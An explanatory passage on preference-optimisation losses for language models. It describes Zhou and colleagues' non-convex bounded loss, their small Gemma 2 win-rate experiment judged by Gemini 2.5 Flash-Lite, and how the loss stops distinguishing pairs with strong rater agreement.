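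With more than two possible responses, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is essentially the only one whose underlying loss scores each response by its own probability alone. Other divergences generally make a response's score depend on the probabilities of all the others, which is impractical for a language model. Zhou and colleagues describe how to avoid this by adding up separate penalties for each response, as another variant, ORPO, already does. Terms that involve the other responses then cancel when we compare two responses. With the log loss, the utility gap becomes a difference in log-odds instead of log-probabilities.

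### The experiment with a non-convex loss

Zhou and colleagues tested one of the unusual losses that Theorem 4.3 permits. For a learned gap of Δ, the loss is

- e^(−Δ) if Δ is at least ln(2/a),
- a − (a²/4)e^Δ if Δ is smaller.

The exponential loss grows without limit as the model's error on a pair increases. The new loss levels off and never exceeds a, so a few pairs with surprising labels cannot dominate training. Larger values of a bring it closer to the exponential loss.

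They trained Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, for 200 steps of 8 comparisons each. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then compared the trained Gemma model's responses with those of a model trained on the exponential loss. The win rates are averages over two runs.

| Value of a | Win rate against the exponential loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | 53.0% |
| 6 | 54.5% |
| 10 | 44.6% |

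Zhou and colleagues call this a toy experiment and say they don't intend it to support firm conclusions. Much of the variation also appears to be noise. The loss with a = 10 is the most similar to the exponential loss, so its win rate should be the closest to 50%, but it is the furthest from it. The experiment doesn't include DPO's logistic loss, so it can't show whether a non-convex loss improves on the standard method.

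The loss also shows how little the learned scores need to resemble utilities. When the odds that raters choose y₁ are below a²/4, the best Δ is half the log-odds, as with the exponential loss. Above that point, the average loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so no finite Δ is best. For a = 3, this happens once more than 69% of raters choose y₁, and for a = 10, once more than 96% do. With a = 3, the loss therefore treats a pair on which 70% of raters agree the same as one on which all of them do, even if the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.
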